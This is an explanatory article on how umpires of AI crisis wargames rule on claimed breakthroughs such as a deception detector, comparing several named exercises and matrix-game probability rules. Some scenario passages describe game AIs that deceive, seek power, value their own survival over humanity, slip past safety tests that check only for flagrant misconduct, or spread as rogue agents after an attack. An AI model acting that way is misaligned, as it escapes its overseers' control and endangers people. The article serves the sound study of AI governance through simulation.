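# How umpires rule on claimed technical breakthroughs in AI crisis exercises

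## What is a breakthrough claim, and who rules on it?

In an AI crisis exercise, people play the parts of governments, AI companies and other bodies, and decide what those bodies would do as an imagined emergency unfolds. Armed forces have run similar exercises about war for some two centuries, under names such as wargame and tabletop exercise, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a wargame needs players who make decisions, some friction that makes the decisions hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. The umpire works out the consequences, and the umpire's decision on a move is called a ruling.

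A breakthrough claim is a move in which a player says that their team achieves a technical result that does not yet exist. Most moves describe things that governments and companies already know how to do, such as imposing an export control or delaying a product. For example, the team playing an AI lab might hand in the move "this round our AI researchers build a reliable detector of deception in our newest model". Such a detector would warn the lab's staff whenever the model was misleading them.

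The umpire has to settle whether the detector works, when it is ready, what other work it displaced, and who knows about it. "Reliable" could mean that it catches nine deceptions in ten or all of them, on this model alone or on its successors too, with few false alarms or many. A round is one cycle of play and stands for a stated period, such as three months, so "this round" sets a deadline that the research may not meet. The staff and computing power that went into the detector could do nothing else in those months. Perhaps only the lab's leadership knows about the detector, or perhaps its government does, or a rival with a spy in the lab.

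*War Gaming Research Forum* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk in which Pete Pellegrino of the US Naval War College described adjudication, the military word for ruling on moves, as applying rules and managing information: "what happened and who knows it". Game truth is what the umpire has decided is true in the simulated world, whether or not any player knows it. *War Gamers' Handbook* (Burns) calls it ground truth and describes closed games, in which the umpire's staff keep it to themselves and give each side a limited and possibly distorted view. For instance, an umpire might decide that the detector misses one deception in five, but tell the lab only that the detector passed every test the lab's staff thought to run. The players then have to decide how far to trust it, as a real lab would.

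Umpires also need to ask what the wording of a claim means. "Our AI researchers" may mean people who study AI or AI systems that do research, which work at different speeds and draw on different budgets. Will Startin, who designs games for the US Navy's Warfare Development Command, told the same forum that his staff go back to the players when an order is unclear, because they need to know the commander's intent before they can rule.

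### How an exercise runs

Players sit in teams, usually one for each government or company, and start from a scenario that describes the situation and each team's resources. In each round, every team agrees on a move and submits it, often in writing. Burns describes Naval War College move sheets on which teams give the action, their reasons for it and the intended outcome. When a player claims a breakthrough, the reasons are useful because they show the umpire what line of research the player has in mind, if any. The umpire then rules on all the moves, tells each team what it would know, and starts the next round. Designers can advance game time between rounds to skip a quiet month.

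The umpire's side can also introduce injects, events the designers wrote beforehand, such as a leaked memo or a cyberattack. After the last round, players from every team hold a debrief, where they discuss what they decided and why.

Umpires rule under time pressure. Pellegrino told the forum that two moves a day in a five-day naval game leave adjudicators about two hours for each day's rulings, and that players in one large game submitted an average of 683 separate orders per move. AI exercises are smaller and shorter. In Intelligence Rising, an exercise about a race to advanced AI, four teams commit their actions without seeing one another's. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that 43 games took almost 200 hours, an average of under five hours each. They also say that ruling on speculative AI research in real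 time can be hard.

### Umpire, white cell and technical adviser

Organisations use titles such as "control", "white cell" and "adjudicator" loosely. Pellegrino treats these as three separate roles. Control oversees the whole event and deals with the sponsor. White cell members play the people around the players, such as a headquarters above them or a unit below, without competing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the adjudicators the "white cell". NATO Allied Command Transformation separates the adjudicator from the facilitator, who keeps time and explains the rules, but notes that one person may fill several roles in a small game. Here, "umpire" means whoever makes the ruling, whatever their title.

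A white cell in Pellegrino's sense matters to the detector move because the lab's players may well ask whether an outside evaluator has confirmed their result, and somebody has to answer as that evaluator. The answer must fit the game truth without revealing all of it.

The technical adviser is an expert who helps the umpire judge whether a move is technically possible. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes discussion-based games in which experts accept a player's idea or offer a counter to it, and the referee staff report the resulting situation back to the players. In Pellegrino's view, experts also follow rules, but each has built them privately from experience, which varies a great deal between experts. An adviser can say what the detector would need and how it might fail, but the umpire still has to turn that advice into an event in the game and decide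 when it happens, what it costs and who learns of it.

### Free, rigid, semi-rigid and open adjudication

Rigid adjudication means settling a move by rules, tables or models that the designer wrote before play. Burns gives chess as the example. The designer might have written a rule that a team with three points invested in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) gets a working detector if it rolls a five or six. The lab has three points but rolls a four, so it doesn't get the detector.

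In free adjudication, the umpire or experts rely on their own judgement instead of fixed tables. For example, the umpire might consult an adviser, then announce that a detector works on short answers but fails on long tasks.

In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules but may modify or overrule their result. Suppose the lab rolls a six, which would give it the detector at once. A cyberattack shut down the lab's computing cluster last round, so the umpire delays the detector by three months.

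In open adjudication, the players discuss the outcome together. The lab explains how its researchers would build the detector, rival teams object, and the group agrees on a tool that works for this one model. A matrix game is similar but more structured. The odds depend on the players' arguments, and a dice roll usually determines the outcome.

Turnitsa lists open adjudication with the other three on a scale of formality. Burns treats open and closed as a separate choice, so an umpire can rule freely in private or in public. Burns's scheme suits breakthrough claims better because an open ruling would reveal the lab's detector to every rival, even if the lab meant to keep it secret.

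Turnitsa finds that rigid adjudication is fast when the system works well, and that free adjudication can cover situations no designer foresaw but takes staff time and is exposed to the umpire's bias. Semi-rigid adjudication also takes staff time, and adds the work of entering data into the system. Open adjudication takes up everyone's time. A purely rigid exercise can handle only breakthroughs listed in advance, and designers often don't foresee the breakthroughs that are claimed.

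Tables do not remove the need for judgement either. The Australian Defence Force's *Adjudication*, a set of notes for a 2020 wargaming course, says that strength ratings for military units shift some of the burden from the adjudicator to the game's designer. The designer who wrote "five or six" decided that three points of research give a one-in-three chance of a detector, on no better evidence than the umpire has on the day. The table does make rulings more consistent, and it offers some protection against the suspicion that the umpire favours one team.

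### Why a missile strike is easier

The same Australian Defence Force notes give an example of a ruling on a weapon. The weapon has a 12% chance of destroying its target, a 9% chance of immobilising it, a 14% chance of disabling its guns and a 65% chance of having no significant effect. The umpire draws a random number, 0.18321, which falls in the 9% band for immobilisation, so the target can no longer move. These percentages are illustrative, but real ones exist. A US defence group supplies algorithms and data on the effectiveness of munitions, which planners also use for actual missions.

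Nobody has tested the detector, because a player invented it ten minutes ago and the model it is meant for exists only in the scenario. An umpire can reason from research on present-day models to the imagined case, but whether the findings apply to it is a judgement.

Umpires of naval games can look up data on a missile, but they also have to rule on questions with little evidence behind them, since there have been few modern great-power wars to learn from. Craig Koerner, whose games at the Naval War College rely on tables that all the teams can consult, told the forum that nobody really knows how to model what an overloaded headquarters fails to notice. Pellegrino doubted that anyone could tell him how to repel twenty bombers from the sea.

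A single ruling can also matter more than it does in a military wargame. A missile that hits removes a ship, and the war goes on. A detector that works on every model could remove the danger that the exercise is about, and a shortcut to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) could win the game for one team in the second round. If the umpire accepts such claims too readily, little is left to decide in the remaining hours. But if the umpire flatly rejects them, players who put their effort into safety research find that it cannot succeed, whatever they do.

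The hardest part of ruling on a claimed breakthrough is that the exercise is often meant to examine the same question the umpire has to answer. For example, a ministry might run an exercise to learn how to act when it cannot tell whether a lab's model is deceptive. An umpire who grants the deception detector in full removes the uncertainty the ministry wanted to study. Jeremy Sepinsky, a game designer at the research centre CNA, said at the forum that no one knows the parameters a model would need for exploratory topics such as future technology, so he recommends argued, narrative rulings for them.

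### Plausible rather than predictive

Burns and colleagues report that participants in the Naval War College forum agreed adjudication should produce "plausible - vice predictive" outcomes ("vice" is naval English for "instead of"), so that players can go on planning and deciding. NATO Allied Command Transformation likewise warns against using wargames on their own to predict probable outcomes. An umpire can therefore grant the detector without making a forecast about deception detection, as long as informed players can accept the ruling as something that might happen and act on it.

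Sepinsky adds an argument against chasing precision. He says the biggest error in any game comes from people's inability to predict their own future decisions, so a more exact combat model does little to make the story more accurate. The same reasoning applies to the detector's error rate, since the difference between 85% and 90% will rarely change what anyone does. It applies less well to whether the detector exists at all, because that determines what choices the players will face.

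The plausibility standard also leaves several rulings open. It excludes absurd answers, but informed people could accept that a detector works, partly works or fails. To choose among these, the umpire needs to know what the exercise is for.

### What teaching, exploring and testing need from a ruling

NATO Allied Command Transformation divides wargames into learning games, in which players learn from their own decisions, and analytic games, in which others learn from those decisions. For breakthrough claims, analytic games need to be divided further into those that explore a question and those that test a plan.

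In a teaching exercise, players should be able to follow the ruling and come away with a sound idea of the subject. If the umpire lets the lab build its deception detector in one round without giving anything up, players may conclude that detecting deception takes only three months of work. The umpire can still grant the move to teach players about what happens after the breakthrough, provided that the debrief makes clear how generous the ruling was.

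An exploratory game needs the umpire to make a ruling that keeps the question open and to record the reasons for it. Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told the forum that in games of discovery and exploration, where the capability is unknown or free to vary, plausible outcomes that illustrate the next steps are enough. According to the Australian Defence Force notes, adjudication serves the analysts as well as the players, and a replay of events without the reasoning rarely helps the analysts. An organiser with time for two runs can grant the detector in one and refuse it in the other, then compare what the government team does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a class of policy games that vary the conditions in this way, which they take from the researcher Elizabeth Bartels.

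A game that tests a plan needs to keep the technology fixed. In Dupree's scheme, a test game locks both the capability and the concept, and requires detailed rulings. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French military doctrine centre, similarly pairs analytical games with rigid rules and the most realistic data possible. If a ministry is testing a response plan that assumes no reliable detector, introducing one in round two changes what is being tested. The umpire would do better to decide before play which breakthroughs can occur, and to rule that this one will not arrive within the period the plan covers. Even then, the game can reveal weak points but cannot prove that the plan works. Dupree's laboratory rarely runs test games, and refers questions that need definite numbers to specialists in modelling and experiment.

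Many exercises mix these purposes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built Intelligence Rising mainly to teach but also use it to explore possible futures, so one ruling on a detector may have to serve both a player new to the subject and a researcher taking notes.

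## How do existing AI exercises handle breakthroughs?

AI exercises differ on whether a player can simply announce a breakthrough. If the lab's team claimed to have built its deception detector, some umpires would rule on the claim as written, while others would ask the team to commit researchers and roll dice. In some exercises, the designers decide what technology exists before play begins, so players can't build a detector during the game.

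### Declaring a result and waiting for the ruling

Intelligence Rising had no rules for research in its early years. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes games in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they had time for. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes with a random number generator, and either told the teams concerned or announced the news at the start of the next turn. A lab's player could therefore claim the detector outright, and the facilitator would refuse it, grant it or grant a weaker version on the spot. Avin and colleagues say that rulings depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", their own picture of how AI and politics work, which facilitators tried to keep sound by following the research.

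The organisers advised players to choose actions that were realistic without being too cautious, and said about one in ten should be something the player gave only a 10% chance of happening. This guidance concerns how likely somebody is to take an action, so it helps a player decide whether a president would really break up a tech company, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a detector would work. The organisers also encouraged players to add details to the facilitator's account of the world, so the lab's player could help describe the detector as well as claim it.

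In one of these games, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator alone determined technological progress. The game ended in 2035 with several sources confirming that AGI existed. Their confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. Players who had spent the session on treaties and budgets therefore learned of the game's biggest technical event through reports.

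After play, the facilitator revealed anything still hidden and asked the players to record any rulings they disagreed with. Avin and colleagues call this step crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. It comes too late to change the game, but it gives an organiser a list of contested rulings to review before the next one.

The Endgame is a more recent game with the same approach. D. Scott Phoenix designed it and previewed it in Berkeley over three rounds, with about 40 players on teams such as OpenAI, the Chinese government, investors, the public and the AI itself. A game designer who attended the preview describes it in *thoughts on ai safety megagame design* (a megagame is a role-playing game for dozens of people). Teams had no budgets, staff or computing power to allocate. To release a new model or launch a cyberattack, a team declared the action, and the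 game master determined the outcome.

The designer's main criticism is that players could not tell what the game master would allow. They didn't know whether building chip factories in Texas used up their whole move, or what would happen if an action wrecked the AI industry or conflicted with another team's plans. Nothing limited how much a team could attempt in one turn, so Phoenix had to trust players not to give themselves absurd powers. Late in the game, the team playing the public tried something like a coup against the US government, and the conflict went unresolved.

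Players were also confused about the AI team, which some thought was an autonomous superintelligence and others thought was a group of people misusing powerful models. A lab can't sensibly claim to detect deception by the AI until the umpire has decided whether the exercise includes an AI that deceives. Even an umpire who accepts free declarations has to tell players at the start what kind of AI they are dealing with.

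In Phoenix's defence, the designer says that he had little time and needed a game he could teach very quickly, because he was about to present it to AI executives at a conference. The light rules may not have made the game much less instructive, either. A commenter on the post had also played the AI Futures Project's exercise, which took more than six hours against an hour and a half for The Endgame, and thought they had learned about as much from each. The commenter wished that both games had responded more accurately to players' ideas, without depending on the "Game Master's time to make quick ad-hoc calls". These are two people's impressions, and the designer saw a single playtest.

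The designer was planning a successor, with playtests in mid-2026, in which teams would draw on a budget of fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital to make their moves. Developing a new model would earn a lab money but might produce something dangerous. The budget would limit how many breakthroughs a team could claim, but the game master would still have to judge whether each one is possible.

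### Earning a result on a technology tree

The makers of Intelligence Rising had already tried a budget for research. In 2019 they added a technology tree, a chart of future technologies in which teams must develop the early ones before starting on those that build on them. According to Avin and colleagues, each organisation had a limited amount of AI "talent" per turn, which it could put into researching new technologies or making products from those it already had. The team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project, and could work in public or in secret.

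Suppose, for illustration, that one six is enough for success. A team with three units of talent on a project rolls three dice and has a 42% chance, because the chance that all three miss is (5/6)³, or 58%. Six units raise the chance of success to 67%, but the team can't use those researchers anywhere else that turn.

*Intelligence Rising*, a short history of the game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains why the makers wrote down rules for research and for resolving actions. The rules made sessions more consistent, let more kinds of people take part fully, and reduced the expertise the facilitator needed. But the makers kept free-form versions for large groups and for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Players who know the field can perhaps argue about a claimed result among themselves, which leaves the facilitator less to judge.

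The version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, has a simpler tree with two lanes, one for language and understanding of the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, teams can build either an AGI that pursues its own goals or a broad collection of AI services, both of which count as radically transformative AI in the game. Teams research the tree's safety technologies in the same way.

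A lab in this version can't announce AGI in the second turn because it has to progress through the levels first. It can advance faster by stealing, and teams with strong cyber capabilities sometimes copied a rival's research secrets late in the game, which could change who was ahead within a single turn. The facilitator has to rule on the theft, often with a dice roll, but doesn't have to decide whether a new scientific idea works.

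The tree also determines what counts as safety research. In one online game, whose players and facilitator later published their recollections, the US team put all its talent into "extrapolated coherent volition", the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the idea makes sense, but in the game a team with enough talent could research it.

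The deception detector is harder to place if the designers did not include it in the technology tree. The lab could pick the nearest safety technology on the tree or use one of the two policy actions that each team gets per turn. Policy actions are free-form, and the facilitator uses judgement to resolve them, considering the team's budget and its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Those scores are more useful for judging a bribe or a blockade than an experiment. Avin and colleagues noticed that some players were happy to innovate "around" the research system by proposing new products or founding new organisations. A tree therefore reduces the number of breakthrough claims that reach the facilitator but does not eliminate them.

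A technology tree also has drawbacks. As the number of available technologies grew, some players in the early structured games picked at random or settled for the first one that seemed good enough. The designers also built in their own view of how AI develops. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they made progress in the game faster than their median estimates so that players would consider that AI might arrive sooner than expected. Real progress later turned out closer to the game's pace than they had expected. If their median estimates had been right, every team would have reached AGI too early, on a timetable that no one in the room had chosen or defended.

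### What the facilitator still decides in Intelligence Rising

When a team reaches the top of the tree and deploys radically transformative AI, a safety check with dice determines how the story ends. The facilitator judges how safe the system is, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that facilitators did this in different ways. If several teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If two teams each have a 70% chance of a safe system, the chance that both are safe is 49%. A lab that has solved alignment can therefore still get a bad ending because of a rival that hasn't, unless it shares the solution.

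In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the deploying team the choice to wait. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players had backgrounds that made them aware of the risks. The rules may be partly responsible, because the victory conditions encourage a race. Companies often ignored safety until the end and then hurried researchers onto the missing safety technologies, which is a reasonable strategy if a team can finish that work in its last turn. Real safety research might take much longer, and a facilitator who wants players to feel this would have to make it slower or require more resources for it.

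In this game, a player would most naturally claim to have built a verifier that rivals will trust as part of a treaty. Some games used an optional defection check for treaties, in which the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, and told it how easy cheating would be based on how much effort had gone into verification. This lets a facilitator handle verification without knowing how the verifier works, but a clever method that took little effort would count for less than a clumsy one that took a lot. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one party with substantial research capacity usually defected.

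The facilitator can also introduce a breakthrough that no player has claimed, as an independent discovery elsewhere in the world. Players in the online game learned that companies outside the game would keep improving AI even after every team had agreed to stop. If a lab wants to keep a result to itself for the rest of the session, the facilitator can use an outside discovery to end its monopoly without ruling that its research failed.

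The same online game shows that even a legal research move can surprise a facilitator. The teams had signed an agreement to stop most work on AI capabilities. The player running Alphabet then openly put talent into human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. He had wanted to keep it secret but wasn't sure how secret actions worked, and he didn't realise that reaching AGI would take another step after this project. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, leaving the company with a single unit of talent. Alphabet rolled for AGI and failed. China later spent years on safety checks before deploying its own advanced AI services, and a roll of a ten-sided die confirmed that they were safe.

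The facilitator later wrote that Alphabet could plausibly have hidden the project, and that he should have used dice to decide whether it did, but the move had caught him off guard. Nobody disputed that the research was possible, since the tree had already established that. The important ruling was about who knew of the project, and the tree was no use for that.

It is hard to tell how often this happened across the 43 games. Facilitators filled in a report form for 17 of them, covering changes to the rules, a narrative of the main events and a ranking of eleven recurring themes. These reports give a good picture of how games unfold, but they don't systematically record rulings and the reasons for them. The three facilitators who supplied the evidence also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper, a limitation they acknowledge.

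### Fixing the AI's progress before play

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they become superhuman by the end of 2027. The group's exercise starts from a similar world and keeps to a similar pace. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the researcher Steven Adler, describes a session with about a dozen people in which he played the AI. The AI gained a few months' worth of progress in each 30-minute round. A claimed shortcut to AGI would have added little to this game because the AI was already on course to outdo the best human researchers.

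Players can still change the pace by political or military means. In one run, a US government that was unusually worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development. In another, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power.

The players also don't control the AI's values. Adler rolled dice for them at the start, which produced an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. In another run, the AI's player drew its goals from a distribution of aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. The AI's alignment is therefore set before any lab does safety research, and one of the players knows what it is.

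Lab players still have reasons to claim safety results. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an undated session listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, includes a leading AI company's management and its safety team among the roles. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice if the outcome is uncertain. The safety team's detector would presumably count as a contested action. The descriptions that hosts and players have published don't include a separate rule for alignment research, and the full rules do not seem to be public. One commenter on *thoughts on ai safety megagame design* guessed that they were ready for publication and asked to see them.

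In a participant's account of the run with the mixed goals, the AI sought power but kept to certain ethical limits. The labs' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not commit. An umpire could rule on the deception detector similarly, by asking what it checks for and whether this AI does that. Such a ruling is easier to explain than a dice roll. It only works if the AI's player honestly tells the umpire what the AI has been doing, and a generous ruling in the second round could expose that player's whole plan.

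The length of time a round represents also affects how bold a claimed breakthrough is. A round stands for one to three months in the Montréal session of the AI Futures Project's game and two years in Intelligence Rising, so a lab that promises a reliable detector "this round" is making a far bolder claim in the Montréal session.

Designers can also write a breakthrough into the opening situation. The Montréal session begins in January 2028, just after a US company has built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Everyone takes this as given, so the umpire doesn't have to rule on it. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, made a retreat game that also borrows from *AI 2027*. The game's safety-focused lab starts with "a potential interpretability breakthrough" and a shortage of money, and teams can dispute the breakthrough's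 value during play.

Contrary Research's game otherwise leaves players free to write their own actions. In each round, which represents six months, five teams each secretly submit one to three actions. A language model acts as game master and resolves them together, without dice. A team could write "our researchers turn the interpretability result into a reliable detector of deception." Under the rules, actions should be specific and every action has trade-offs, so a team should expect the detector to come with some drawback. Since teams have two minutes to submit, a claim will include very little technical argument.

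### Scripting the whole crisis

RAND, a US research organisation, does not provide for player breakthroughs in its Day After AGI exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario about a robot insurgency. In each two-hour run, 10 to 16 people played senior officials who advise the US President over two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through networks around the world.

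An expert briefs the players on each turn and answers their questions, and the facilitator leads the discussion, playing the National Security Advisor. Players recommend what the President should do, but nobody determines whether it succeeds. The second turn follows the script regardless of their advice in the first, and players review that advice in light of the new facts. Only a week passes between the turns, so no lab could have built much in that time.

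With a script, the organisers can check the technical content in advance instead of ruling on speculative research under time pressure. Different groups also face nearly the same crisis, although Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs. One group was mostly senior analysts, and another was entirely current or former government officials. Participants in all four runs asked for better ways to trace an AI-enabled attack to its source, so the organisers could be fairly confident that the request was not a side effect of one facilitator's ruling. It may still be a side effect of the scenario, which opens with a mystery about who launched the attack.

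RAND's notetakers record which capabilities the players wish they had and treat the gaps as a finding. In these runs, players wanted to be able to shut down selected machines, to capture and study a rogue AI model quickly, and to understand its motives well enough to communicate with it. A player in The Endgame might have declared such a tool and asked the game master to approve it. A government deciding what to fund before a crisis may learn more from RAND's list than from a ruling on whether the tool worked.

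On the other hand, the players never find out what the tool would have changed. They give up nothing to get it, so they can ask for everything. They also don't experience awkward cases, such as a detector whose warning half the officials don't believe, unless the scenario writers thought of them. Some RAND sessions partly make up for this by asking the players what could have been done before the crisis to prevent or soften it.

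A scripted exercise can still show how hard it is to judge a lab's claims from outside. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that governments had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks and could not confidently assess the level of risk. A government would have the same problem if a lab claimed to have built a deception detector.

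### The designs side by side

For each exercise, the table shows who would rule on a claimed breakthrough like the deception detector, what rule would apply, and what the players can see.

| Exercise | Who decides | By what rule | What players can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, early free-form games | The facilitator | Judgement, sometimes with a random number generator | General news each turn and some private results; hidden facts at the debrief |
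| Intelligence Rising, September 2020 to July 2024 | Dice for research on the tree; the facilitator for policy actions and for how safe an advanced system is | Research capacity spent on a predefined tree; judgement informed by each team's powers and budget for the rest | The tree and all public moves; secret moves only if a team discovers them |
| The Endgame | The game master | Discretion, with no budget for moves | Little in advance about what the game master will allow |
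| AI Futures Project's exercise | The designers for the pace of AI; dice or a random draw for its values; the facilitator for contested actions | The *AI 2027* timetable, then judgement, with dice if the outcome is uncertain | What their character would know; the AI's player also knows its values |
| Contrary Research's game | A language model | Free-text moves resolved together, without dice | The shared state of the world, their own scores and private feedback; all scores at the end |
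| RAND's Day After AGI exercises | The scenario's authors, before play | Two scripted turns, with no rulings on research | The same briefing for everyone, and an expert who answers questions |

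## How does an umpire judge whether a claim is plausible?

When a claim isn't on the designers' lists, the umpire has a few minutes to decide whether it is plausible, based on the player's explanation and what other people in the room know. The best-known method for making this ruling is the matrix game, in which the players' arguments set the odds for a dice roll. British military trainers use it for subjects such as cyberattacks, where there are few past results to base the odds on.

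### The matrix-game procedure

The method comes from Chris Engle, a hobby game designer in the United States. Wargaming Miscellany's *28 years later* (2016), a memoir by one of the first people to run matrix games in Britain, traces it to an article Engle wrote in May 1988 for *The Nugget*, a British wargamers' newsletter. In the next issue, he described how two players give opposing accounts of an event's outcome and argue over which is better, with a referee deciding if they can't agree quickly. Engle published fuller rules in 1992.

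According to Wargame Developments (2019), the hobby group behind *The Nugget*, Engle wanted one player to be able to role-play a whole country, including its culture and beliefs. Earlier designers had tried to give everything a number, but Engle gave players a "matrix" of words, such as "morale", "fear" and "supply lines", from which to build arguments. British players soon found they could manage without the word list, but they kept the form of the argument, which was an action, a result and three reasons. In the group's example, the Duke of Wellington fortifies a town, which improves its defences, because he has trained labour, an experienced engineer and money from London.

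Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, recommends a version with a fixed place for objections. Tom Mouat is a British Army major who has run matrix games since 1988. His procedure has five steps:

1. The player names one action or event. Mouat allows only one per turn, because choosing it shows what the team thinks matters most.
2. The player states the intended effect in a form that others can measure.
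3. The player gives reasons why it would work.
4. The other players give reasons why it might not, if they can think of any.
5. The umpire weighs both sets of reasons and, if there is still real doubt, the player rolls.

In the common dice rule, the player rolls two six-sided dice and succeeds on a total of 7 or more. Each strong reason in favour of the claim adds 1 to the roll, and each strong reason against it subtracts 1. A claim with evenly matched arguments has a 58% chance of success, because 21 of the 36 possible rolls total at least 7.

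| Reasons for minus reasons against | Total needed on the dice | Ways out of 36 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 5 or more | 30 | 83% |
| 0 | 7 or more | 21 | 58% |
| −2 | 9 or more | 10 | 28% |
| −4 | 11 or more | 3 | 8% |

A single reason changes a claim's chance by the most percentage points when the sides are close. One good objection lowers the chance of an evenly argued claim from 58% to 42%, but that of a claim already at −3 only from 17% to 8%.

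Mouat presents this as mainly a rule for recreational games. He used it for years, but for policy and analytical games he now prefers to have everyone in the room pick a card showing how likely they think success is. The facilitator combines the cards and rolls against the result. For umpires who want to choose a probability first and still roll two dice, he gives these target scores: 4 or more for 90%, 6 or more for 70%, 9 or more for 30%, and 11 or more for 10%.

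A 58% starting chance of success is a poor fit for breakthrough claims. Mouat calls the 8 points above even odds a "narrative bias", which helps the story along, and he thinks sensible arguments should succeed automatically unless somebody challenges them. That works when a government wants to call a summit, but a lab that announces a deception detector is claiming something nobody has done. Under these rules, the lab gets the detector without a roll if no one at the table knows enough to object, so the umpire has to find the objections if the players don't. For technical subjects, Mouat accepts a panel of experts, provided they can explain their reasons and say how the move might fail. An umpire can also start a breakthrough claim at a required roll of 9 or more, then improve its chances based on the player's reasons.

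### Making a vague claim arguable

Players can't argue usefully about "a reliable detector of deception" until they know what it does. Balagan's *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games*, written by a hobbyist after a Second World War game, describes the usual fault. Players said what their troops did but left out the benefit they wanted, and some of their reasons had no basis in the briefing or in earlier play. The proposed remedy is a form with a space for each part, so that players notice an empty one. For a claimed breakthrough, four questions do the same work:

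- What can the team do now that it could not do before?
- On which system?
- By what route?
- What earlier result does it build on?

The first question is about the effect. If the lab's player replies, "We can trust our model," the umpire should ask again, because that describes an attitude rather than what the tool does. The umpire could rule on an answer such as "When the model answers questions about its own plans, we get a warning for at least nine lies in ten, and a false alarm on no more than one honest answer in a hundred." If the player adds that the regulator will accept the result, the umpire leaves that part out of the roll. Mouat considers it pointless to argue that another player's character is persuaded when someone can ask that player.

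The second question usually narrows the claim to the lab's newest model, so the ruling doesn't cover that model's successors or a rival's system.

A player who explains the route to a claimed breakthrough gives opponents something specific to attack. For example, the lab might say that it will train a small classifier, a program that sorts cases into types, on the signals inside the model, using conversations in which staff told the model to lie. "Our researchers work harder" is not a route. The Wargaming Miscellany memoir describes a newcomer whose first argument was "I win!" It failed because he did not have three reasons to support it. A player who announces AGI without a route makes much the same move.

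The fourth question is what the lab already has. Mouat distinguishes reasonable assumptions from established facts, which are stated in the briefings or won in earlier rounds. An umpire can reasonably assume that a leading lab employs good researchers, but the lab gets credit for a detector that worked on an older model only if it won that result earlier or found it in its briefing. A rival's success can count too. In de Nooijer and Stolk's *REAIM War Game*, a teaching game about military AI made for the Dutch government, teams pay to roll for research, and the chance of success rises by 10 percentage points for each other faction that already has the capability. A team must also have the first level of a technology before it tries for the second.

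With those answers, the lab's player can put forward a proper argument. The lab has two reasons in favour. It recorded several hundred ordered lies last round, and it has full access to the model's internals. Rival players and the technical adviser offer four against:

- A model that lies on request may look different inside from one that lies for its own purposes.
- The lab has no confirmed case of unprompted lying to test the classifier on.
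- The method has only worked on a smaller, older model.
- Three months leaves time for one attempt.

Another player objects that "ordered lies aren't real lies". The umpire doesn't count this, because it repeats the first objection. Mouat warns that players often reword a reason slightly to gain points, and that a facilitator may need to count two or three weak reasons as one. Somebody else says the detector would make the lab overconfident. In Mouat's view, a player who objects to the consequences of an action has already accepted that it works, so the umpire saves that point for the discussion of what happens next.

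The balance is −2, so the lab needs 9 or more and has a 28% chance. The player rolls an 8, so the attempt fails. The umpire uses the objections to explain why. The classifier catches the lies that the lab ordered, but nobody can show that it catches any others.

### Five steps at 60%

Players who argue about the detector as one event can miss how many things have to go right. The lab must first collect cases in which it knows the model was being deceptive. It must then find an internal signal that differs between honest and deceptive answers, and the signal must also work on kinds of deception that are not in the collection. False alarms must be rare enough for staff to act on the warnings, and the detector must keep working after the model's next update.

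If each of the five steps has a 60% chance of success and none affects the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. This is the bottom row of the table, compared with 58% for a single roll with balanced arguments. Players who hear the plan told as a story will tend to overrate it, because each step sounds more likely than not.

The lab's players can fairly reply that the steps are correlated. Suppose the umpire thinks there is an even chance that anyone can read deception from the model's internal signals at all. If so, each step has a 90% chance, and if not, each has 30%. Each step still has a 60% chance on average, but the chance of completing all five is 59% in the first case and almost zero in the second, which averages to about 30%. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be the full 60%.

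They can also say that the lab could get a working detector by another route. If the lab has a fallback for every step, as good as the first method and independent of it, the chance of success rises to 84% for each step and 42% for the whole plan. Two complete and separate routes, each with an 8% chance, give only a 15% chance that at least one works. Fallbacks take staff and computing power, so the umpire should count only those to which the lab has committed both.

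An umpire can also unfairly make a project look hopeless, perhaps without meaning to, by cutting it into more steps. If a step with a 60% chance of success is split into two equally likely and independent halves, each half has a 77% chance. An umpire who gives each half 60% lowers the chance of the whole step to 36%. The umpire should also judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones worked. For example, a lab that has already found a signal that holds across many kinds of deception has probably learned things that help with false alarms.

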